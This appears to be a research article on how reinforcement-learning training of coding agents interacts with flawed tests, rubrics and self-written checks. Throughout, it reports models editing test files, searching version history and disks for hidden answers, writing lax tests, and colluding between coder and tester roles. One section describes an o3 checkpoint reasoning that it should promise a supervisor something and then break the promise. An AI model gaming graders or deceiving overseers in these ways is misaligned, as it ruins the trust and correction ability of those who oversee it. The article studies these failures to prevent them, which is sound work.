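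CodeMidas then runs each task's tests in six fresh containers, which are isolated copies of the environment. The tests must fail on the starting code in two containers and pass on the reference solution in the other four. The required failures serve the same purpose as the red step in test-driven development, and the repetition screens out tests with unstable results.

The model in training gets the statement and the incomplete project. The tests are added to its environment only after it finishes, so it can't copy its own output into an expected answer or change a 90 to 100.

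The expected answers are still wrong wherever the original program is wrong. If the shop's code had used `>`, an agent that described it faithfully would have written "orders above 100 euros". The statement and the tests would agree, but neither would match the shop's policy. This does little harm in training, where the model only has to do what the statement asks. It would be worse if the agent guessed what the shop had meant and wrote "100 euros or more", because the recorded answer for a 100-euro order would still be 100 and correct solutions would fail. This could easily happen, since about half of the models' descriptions in the experiment with buggy Java functions gave the correct behaviour instead of what the code did.

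A later stage can find such conflicts. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent compares the attempts with the statement, the tests and the reference solution. If a wrong program passed the tests or a correct one failed them, CodeMidas discards the whole task rather than adjusting the tests, so no solution can influence a test's expected result. But the reviewer is a language model, and language models have been poor judges of finished programs in other experiments. Ye and colleagues give no error rate for the tests that survive.

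### What training does with a weak test

MiMo made 32 attempts at each task, and an attempt scored 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If 8 of the 32 pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If two of the eight passing programs are wrong and pass only because the tests are weak, they still get the same +0.75 as the six correct ones.

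A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose a share *h* of attempts uses an exploit that always passes, and the rest are honest and pass with probability *p*. If the next round of attempts copies only those that passed, the new share of exploits is

*h*′ = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *p*)

which multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1/*p*. If honest work succeeds 20% of the time, an exploit that starts at 1% of attempts reaches 56% after three rounds. If honest work succeeds 80% of the time, it takes 21 rounds to pass one half. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and honest attempts improve along the way, so these figures aren't forecasts. They do show that exploits spread fastest on hard tasks. They also show why a loophole that one agent in a hundred would find matters more in training than in ordinary use. If the batch size of 32 that Ye and colleagues report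 refers to tasks, MiMo made 1,024 attempts per update, or about 72,000 in the first 70 updates.

The simplest exploit is to find the answer in files left in the environment. To prevent this, CodeMidas deletes compiled files, cached copies and the project's own tests for the missing feature. It then has an agent try to cheat by searching everything the solver could see, including installed copies of the same project. If a second review confirms that a leak would let a solver skip the work, CodeMidas rejects the task.

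Ye and colleagues also trained MiMo on about 8,000 tasks sampled before the cleaning, to measure its effect. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training on each set. DeepSWE is an outside benchmark, and the validation tasks come from CodeMidas.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas validation |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000, uncleaned and unfiltered | 17.1 | 40.2 |
| 1,000, cleaned and filtered | 17.6 | 41.3 |
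| 5,545, cleaned and filtered | 21.7 | 44.7 |

On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the full set led the uncleaned one by only 0.6 points. The uncleaned set lacked all of the safeguards, so better tests may not explain the difference. One of the filters keeps only tasks that a strong model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Removing such tasks would help even if the remaining tests were no more accurate.

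MiMo learned more than the quirks of these tests. It improved on all five outside benchmarks, including a rise from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE. It also ran a wider variety of checks after its last edit, with distinct commands per attempt rising from 2.0 to 2.5. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task and stage of training (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). This is a correlation, and the checks may simply be a sign of more careful attempts. But MiMo's reward never depended on its own checks, so making them easy to pass would not have increased its reward.

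### Models that search for the answer

If an environment doesn't protect its tests, a model can learn to change them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of doing the tasks.

Better protection doesn't necessarily stop models from looking for the answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answer, and nearly every model tried to recover it anyway. Some looked through the project's history for the developers' later fix, and some went on to read the files where git, the version control software, stores old versions of the code. Others searched the disk for a newer copy of the source or for the hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and models differed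 in how often they tried and how far they went.

Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. Models take the shortcut mostly on hard problems, which fits, since an exploit gains the most over honest work there. But the evidence comes from models that were already trained, and other explanations are possible. Programmers often read a project's history when looking for a bug, and a model could have picked up the habit from them, though that hardly explains why it would search for hidden tests. Training two copies of the same model, one with leaks and one without, would test Gui's explanation more directly.

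Training in an environment without shortcuts may not stop an agent from looking for them either. An agent that looks for a shortcut, finds none, and then solves the problem honestly still earns the full reward, so training reinforces the search along with the solution. Only a penalty for searching would reliably discourage it.

### The requirement or the grader

Even if the tests were flawless and nothing leaked, a model that tries to meet the requirement and a model that tries to work out what the grader will accept would both pass. They would earn the same reward as long as both aims lead to the same solution.

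Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the aims by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. If *f* is one of the two styles, the measure is

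gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when users prefer it

The gap should be negative for a model that serves users and positive for one that follows the grader. The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a model that read them in a prompt might realise it was being tested.

They applied this to saved copies, or checkpoints, from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more on average, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

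The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

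In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and that it would therefore make the promise and break it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which involved falsifying reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested Redwood's two test-editing models. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary model and 15 for the test-editing version. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the test-editing models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

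The evidence of a trend during training comes from a single run, and on two of the four main coding evaluations it was mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The o3 run may have been unusual. The documents may also not have worked on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

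### Varied tasks

Developers want varied tasks so that models learn skills that carry over to new tasks, which is why CodeMidas covers 23 programming languages. But variety may also encourage models to pay attention to the grader.

Researchers have begun to describe mathematically how training spreads a habit like this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. Let *s* measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let *w* be the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

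change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w* × Δ*s*]

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive when the update makes outputs with the trait more likely. It accounts for the whole first-round rise to 4.8% in the earlier calculation, where an exploit started at 1% and honest work succeeded 20% of the time. The last term covers changes (Δ*s*) in the trait score of the same output, which can occur when researchers measure the trait inside the model. This term is zero if they score only the text by a fixed rule.

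Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a framework for measuring such training pressures, so that researchers can use numbers to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it, more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 100 attempts can reinforce each such trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce reward-seeking.

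The same reasoning favours good general strategies, such as reading the requirement carefully. Reward-seeking has an edge over them only on tasks where the tests and the requirement disagree. If the tests are wrong on 2% of tasks, a model that follows the grader earns more reward on those tasks and the same on the others. Better tests would shrink this advantage, but they would not push a model away from reward-seeking once it had learned it, because both strategies earn the same reward even when the tests are perfect.

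### Rubrics that change during training

A research report or a piece of advice has no test suite, so a language model often scores each answer against a rubric. Developers can write the rubric before training and keep it fixed. This keeps scores comparable, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the same gaps throughout training. For example, if a rubric for medical reports gives credit for citing at least five studies, the model may learn to cite five studies whether or not they support its claims.

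Some methods therefore add criteria as training goes on. Online Rubrics Elicitation (2025) compares answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. DR Tulu, a 2025 model for writing research reports, was trained with "evolving rubrics", which also draw on information that the model finds during training. *RLAnything* (2026) keeps training the grader alongside the model. On computer-use and household tasks, updating the grader and the tasks together gave better final results than leaving them fixed. These tasks have clear outcomes, however, so the result may not hold for essays and advice.

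Preregistration is meant to prevent people from changing a check after seeing the work, but training differs from a single study because more answers are always coming. Suppose a reviewer notices the irrelevant citations and adds the criterion "each cited study supports the sentence that cites it". If the criterion applies only to later answers, it is fixed before they are written, just as the original rubric was fixed before the first ones. The purpose of the report justifies the criterion. Some answers that would have passed under the original rubric will now fail, but the reviewer gains nothing from whether an answer passes or fails.

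If the model could edit the rubric, it could delete the citation requirement and collect the points. This is an attempt that always passes in the formula for exploits, and training would make it more common. The model might also make honest corrections, as models did when Gallego let them rewrite rubrics with a planted loophole, but a reward based on the edited rubric would not distinguish them from self-serving edits. Loosening a rubric can be legitimate, since a reviewer may find that five studies is too many for a narrow question, but someone who doesn't benefit from the higher score should approve the change.

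A separate reviewer can still lose its independence by relying too much on the answers. If most of the model's reports give the same wrong dose for a drug, the reviewer may turn that dose into a criterion. The rubric then repeats the model's error, just as the assertion `total(100) == 100` repeated the function's bug. Criteria taken from differences between answers may also reward length or style, if that is mainly how the preferred answers differ from the rest. Facts in a new criterion should therefore come from a source outside the answers.

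Progress is also hard to measure when the rubric changes. A falling score may mean the model got worse or the rubric got stricter. To tell which, developers can keep a second rubric out of training and use it, unchanged, to score answers from the beginning and end of training.

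## Training on checks that the model writes itself

Good test suites take a lot of work to write, so some researchers have the model in training write the checks as well as the solutions. To apply "checks first" in each attempt, the model writes a check, software locks it, and the model then writes a solution and earns a reward if the solution passes. Although every check is fixed before its solution exists, training over many attempts still shifts the checks toward ones the model can pass.

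### How a reward for passing changes the checks

Let *x* be the task, *c* the check, *s* the solution, and *R* the reward, which is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, change the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. When one model writes both texts, that direction is the sum of a solution term and a check term:

E[*R* × ∇log P(*s* | *x*, *c*)] + E[*R* × ∇log P(*c* | *x*)]

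Each ∇log P is the change in the weights that would make that text more likely. The solution term makes passing solutions more likely. The check term makes a check more likely whenever the solution that follows passes it, whether or not the check is correct, so it favours the checks that the model passes most often.

Suppose the model passes strict checks 40% of the time and lax ones 95% of the time, and 10% of the checks it writes are lax. In a simple "exponentiated" update, each kind of check has its share multiplied by *e* raised to the power of its pass rate (for a step size of 1), and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The odds of a lax check therefore grow by

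*e*^(0.95 − 0.40) = *e*^0.55 ≈ 1.73

per update. Lax checks make up half of the total after four updates and about 96% after ten. The average reward rises from 0.46 to 0.93, although the solver has not improved at all.

Like the earlier calculation for exploits, this one is not a forecast, because it assumes that both pass rates stay constant, that there are only two kinds of check, and that nothing holds the model near its original behaviour. If the model already passed strict checks 80% of the time, lax checks would make up only 33% of the total after ten updates. The pull toward lax checks is therefore again strongest on hard tasks, where good checks are also most useful.

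A check can also be easy to pass because it repeats the solver's mistake. Suppose the model misses the word "inclusive" in the shop's rule 70% of the time, independently in its tests and its functions. A test that wrongly expects `total(100)` to be 100 then passes 70% of the time, while the correct test, which expects 90, passes 30% of the time. The check term trains the model to write the wrong test more often, and the solution term trains it to write the wrong function more often, so each becomes more likely to pass with the other. If the model misread the rule only 30% of the time, the same training would favour the correct reading.

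Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple version of this incentive by having two small models answer a question and then grade their own answer. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95, while its actual score, based on overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. When the overlap score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Because the models graded after answering, the experiment didn't test checks written first, but rewarding the grade affects the weights in the same way in either order.

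### Withholding credit from the check

A developer can drop the check term, so that the model learns only from its solutions. In another of Africa and Ting's conditions, the models still graded themselves, but the grade did not affect the reward. On summarisation, the gap between the grade and the actual score fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. On arithmetic and sentiment, where right answers are clear, the models hardly overrated themselves.

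But dropping the check term doesn't correct a wrong check. The solver still learns to satisfy it, and the same weights then write the next check. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied such a loop with Qwen3-4B, a small model they had first trained to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". This is close to the shop's boundary error.

In each round, the model wrote a one-sentence specification, a program that implemented it, and a call to that program. The program's output was the expected answer. The model then saw only the specification and the call, predicted the output eight times, and trained on the predictions that matched. It received no reward for writing an expected answer that it could match.

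The misreading persisted after three rounds, when the model gave the true answer to separate test questions in at most 3% of samples in each of the four runs. In all 1,302 tasks that the researchers audited, the model's own program had produced the answer that follows from the misreading. Chauhan and colleagues point out that this second result is nearly true by construction, because running a program cannot contradict a mistake already in it.

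The original model, from before the misreading was planted, then wrote the program that supplied the answers. The share of true answers rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. This is an upper bound on what an independent author can do, because developers rarely have a copy of the model that they know is free of the error.

Some errors barely decreased even when correct answers were available. The researchers had also taught the model to count "the *k*-th smallest" from zero, and it did so on nearly every sample. The loop trained only on tasks that the model got right between one and seven times out of eight, so that there was something to learn. In one run, 395 of 428 "*k*-th smallest" tasks had the correct answer in the first round, but the model almost never produced it, so almost none of these tasks entered training. After six rounds, the misreading rate had fallen only from 100%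 to 96%.

The corrections also had side effects. As the model learned to include the limit in "at most *n*", it increasingly counted the next larger number when the limit was missing from the list. In one sample it listed 17 among the prices "at most 16". The limit was missing in only 4 of the 10,924 generated tasks. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the model for tasks with the limit missing, it wrote none in the 2,061 attempts that they could check. Instead, it often changed the specification, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". An independent author who follows that sentence will get the same answer as the misreading.

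A separate part of the study shows that training a model only on solutions can change the tasks it writes with the same weights. This part focused on mistakes that the model already made about Python's rounding and division. In one run, the number of tasks that could expose these mistakes fell within two rounds from 60 to 20 for rounding and from 128 to 24 for division.

### Rewarding tests that separate right from wrong programs

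Another approach keeps the reward for writing checks but bases it on something other than a pass. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, in which one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each task. The training data also supply tests for every task. A program counts as correct if it passes all the supplied tests, and the model's reward for a program is the number of them it passes.

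A test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it instead loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose the model has written ten discount functions, six of them correct and four wrong because they use `>` instead of `>=`.

| Test | Correct programs accepted (of 6) | Wrong programs accepted (of 4) | Share of all programs that pass | CURE's reward |
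|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total(50) == 50` | 6 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| `total(100) == 90` | 6 | 0 | 60% | +4 |
| `total(100) == 100` | 0 | 4 | 40% | −4 |
| `total(100) == 7` | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A reward for passing would favour the first test, which cannot detect the bug. CURE favours the second.

Across five benchmarks and two Qwen2.5 models, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points, and the share of tasks solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points. When the model wrote 16 programs and submitted the one that passed the most of its own tests, the gain was 9.0 points, so the tests had become more useful for choosing between programs.

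Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding any test that accepted all the correct programs, whether or not it rejected wrong ones. Wrong programs then passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward. The tests were laxer, but the effect was far smaller than the collapse in the worked example. The simpler reward still depended on programs known to be correct, so a test that repeated the solver's mistake received no reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model that only has to pass its own checks.

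Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". Their system, CoVer, rewards a test according to how much its verdicts reveal about the share of supplied tests that each program passes, so a test that every program passes gets no reward. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.2% of tasks on average before this training and 33.5% after training on programs alone. Adding test-writing with CoVer's reward raised the average to 35.9%, while adding it with the simpler reward for accepting correct programs raised it to only 33.9%. Two training runs of the full system differed by 0.6 points, so the simpler reward's 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

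Both systems rely on the supplied tests to identify the correct programs. If the shop's supplied tests cover orders of 50 and 150 euros but not 100, all ten functions in the table count as correct. The test that expects 90 then rejects four programs counted as correct, so it can no longer earn a positive reward. As a result, the model does not learn to test the cases that the supplied tests miss.

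### Agreement without a known answer

Other systems use no supplied tests and treat agreement between programs and tests as a sign that both are right. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests one such system, Sol-Ver, on Llama 3.1 8B. The model writes several programs and a set of tests for each problem. If any program passes all the tests, the training treats it and the tests as correct. The model learns to prefer passing programs to failing ones, and to prefer these tests to tests with the same inputs but different expected answers.

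This is close to the reward for passing in the worked example, but the tests did not become laxer over three rounds of training.

| | MBPP, before | MBPP, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs correct | 38.6% | 41.0% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Expected answers correct | 42.7% | 51.8% | 20.1% | 41.5% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 12.8% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

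Lin and colleagues measured the last row on 400 wrong programs per benchmark, so falls of two or three points could be due to chance. The improvement in expected answers is much clearer. In one example, the model had to say how many whole minutes there are in 3,781 seconds. Its test expected 3 after the first round, 61 after the second, and 63, the right answer, after the third.

Several safeguards probably slowed any drift. The model worked out each expected answer several times and took the most common result, though this doesn't help with a misreading that the model makes most of the time. The software chose test inputs that ran different parts of the program and gave varied outputs, since a program that always returns "true" could otherwise pass. Three rounds may also be too few for the drift to show.

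*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses lax tests. A tester rewarded only for agreeing with the likely correct programs could write `assert True`, so ZeroCoder also rewards it for rejecting mutants, the slightly damaged copies used in mutation testing. But ZeroCoder makes the mutants from a program it has selected as probably correct. If that program has the shop's boundary bug, the self-confirming test earns both rewards, one for agreeing with the buggy program and the other for rejecting the correct function, which is treated as a mutant.

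ZeroCoder still improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code generation by 14.5% relative to its starting score, without using any correct answers. Fan and colleagues found that the rule for choosing the likely correct programs became less reliable as the model changed, a problem they call "selector drift". Using ten tasks with known answers to readjust the rule during training raised the improvement to 21.6%. A small amount of outside evidence can evidently help a lot, at least when the model is often right to begin with.

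### Collusion and separate models

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a single model that writes both the program and the tests will collude with itself if it can see the program while writing the tests. It can write trivial tests, because the extra reward it gets as a coder makes up for the reward it loses as a tester. This depends on how the trainer assigns credit. If the trainer applies only the tester's reward to the text of a test, the model gains nothing directly from helping the coder, and any collusion has to come through the shared weights.

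Code-A1 uses two models with opposing rewards. The coder gets a higher reward when its program passes the tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when the program fails. The tester could exploit this by writing tests with wrong expected answers, so the system runs every test on a reference solution and replaces wrong answers with the reference's output. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests were valid before correction. When the reward depended only on validity, the tester drifted toward trivial tests.

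For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on three coding benchmarks was 56.95% with Code-A1, 56.23% when the coder trained on human-written tests, and 55.88% when one model wrote both the code and the tests. With 7 billion parameters, the three scores were within 0.4 points of each other. These comparisons do not measure collusion, because the single model never saw the programs it was testing. According to *RM -RF* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with *UTRL*, a similar system with two competing models, wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

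Hiding the program from Code-A1's tester lowered the coder's average score from 56.95% to 55.00%. Seeing the code usually hurts, but it probably helped here because the reference solution kept the tester from passing on wrong expected answers copied from the program. The tester could still use the program to find inputs likely to break it.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more strictly. A Test agent reads a bug report and the faulty project and writes a test without seeing any attempted repair. Software confirms that the test fails on the faulty code, then freezes the test. A Repair agent can then revise the program up to five times in response to the test's results, but cannot change the test. Both agents start from the same Qwen model and train separately.

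The Test agent receives no reward if its test passes on the faulty code or fails on the developers' fix. Otherwise the reward is 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separates correct from incorrect repairs in a labelled collection. The Repair agent trains mainly on an official test, and receives its largest rewards only if its repair also passes the full official suite. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

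| Source of the frozen test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official test | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The untrained agent's tests met all the usual conditions: it wrote them first, without seeing the solution, and the solver could not edit them. They still made the results worse. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. Training raised this to 62.2%, and the tests then improved the results. The whole system improved from 61.2% to 72.6%, but part of that gain came from better repair skills and extra computation.

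Tao and colleagues also trained the Repair agent on generated tests instead of official ones. Its final score was 70.9%, compared with 72.6% when trained on official tests. One reason may be that a faulty test can teach the agent to prefer a wrong repair, since a correct repair that the test rejects earns a reward of 0.1, while a wrong repair that satisfies it earns 0.2.

Separating the roles prevents the Repair agent from adjusting the test, but two copies of one model can still misread a bug report in the same way. Tao and colleagues want to combine both roles in one set of weights, but say that "degenerate coordination", in which the roles adapt to each other instead of to the task, must be solved first. Neither they nor the Code-A1 team measured how often collusion occurs.

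Once a tester has learned from reliable answers, developers can freeze it and use its tests to train another model. Wang and colleagues did this using a tester trained with CURE, and the second model improved about as much as it did with supplied tests. That run lasted 150 steps, and a longer one would give the second model more opportunity to exploit the tester's weaknesses.

### Grading on held-out tests

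If held-out tests determine the reward, the model can still write checks to use while it works, but passing them earns no reward by itself. The check term remains, but it now favours checks that lead to correct solutions, so a lax check is worth writing only if it helps as much as a strict one.

This incentive encourages the right behavior but may be weak. When Xiaomi's MiMo trained on hidden tests, attempts that included the model's own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often. If the checks caused that whole difference, the odds of writing them would grow by about 4% per update in the earlier example, compared with 73% for lax checks under a reward for passing. Developers also have to obtain the held-out tests, and a developer who has them for every task has already done the work that self-written checks were supposed to avoid.

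Held-out tests are needed at least to measure progress. *ATGen* (2025) compares two coders, one trained on tests from the paper's own tester and the other on tests from an ordinary model. The first coder's reward is higher and keeps rising. But a different tester scored each coder, so the reward curves alone cannot show which one writes better programs.

A formal verifier, a program that proves whether code meets a mathematical specification, removes wrong verdicts in a different way. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model proposes specifications, tries to write programs that satisfy them, and learns from the verifier's decisions. A program that violates the specification cannot pass, but the specification itself may be wrong. If the model proposes a discount on orders above 100 euros, a function that gives that discount can pass even if the task required a different rule.

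### Rewarding the habit of writing checks first

A developer could instead reward the model for writing checks before the solution, hoping that it would also do so in tasks that come without tests. The simplest rule would reward the model whenever it saves a test before editing the program. However, `assert True` would satisfy that rule, and so would a test derived from a solution that the model had already worked out in its reasoning.

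Requiring the test to fail first and pass later rules out `assert True` but not other token tests. Every test that calls `total` fails until the function exists, so the assertion `total(50) == 50` fails at first and passes later, even if the function contains the boundary bug. Token tests take little effort and rarely prevent a pass, so training would probably favour them for the same reason that it favours lax checks.

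To find out whether writing tests first is useful, researchers would have to measure which programs the tests reject. They could run each test on programs known to be right or wrong, including the model's own failed attempts, and count matched failures, where a program passes the model's tests but fails the held-out ones. They would also need to compare the model with a second one that has the same training and budget but writes its tests after the program. Otherwise, any gain might come from more testing. They would then give both models new kinds of tasks without the reward to see whether the habit lasts.

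None of the training systems described here rewards agents solely for settling their checks before the solution. In ExecCritic, software enforces that order, so the agents don't need to learn it. Tao and colleagues mention Repair-R1, a 2025 system built around testing before repair, but a gain from such training could come from better tests as well as from testing first. MiMo developed a wider range of checks without any reward for testing, but it ran them after its last edit to the program.
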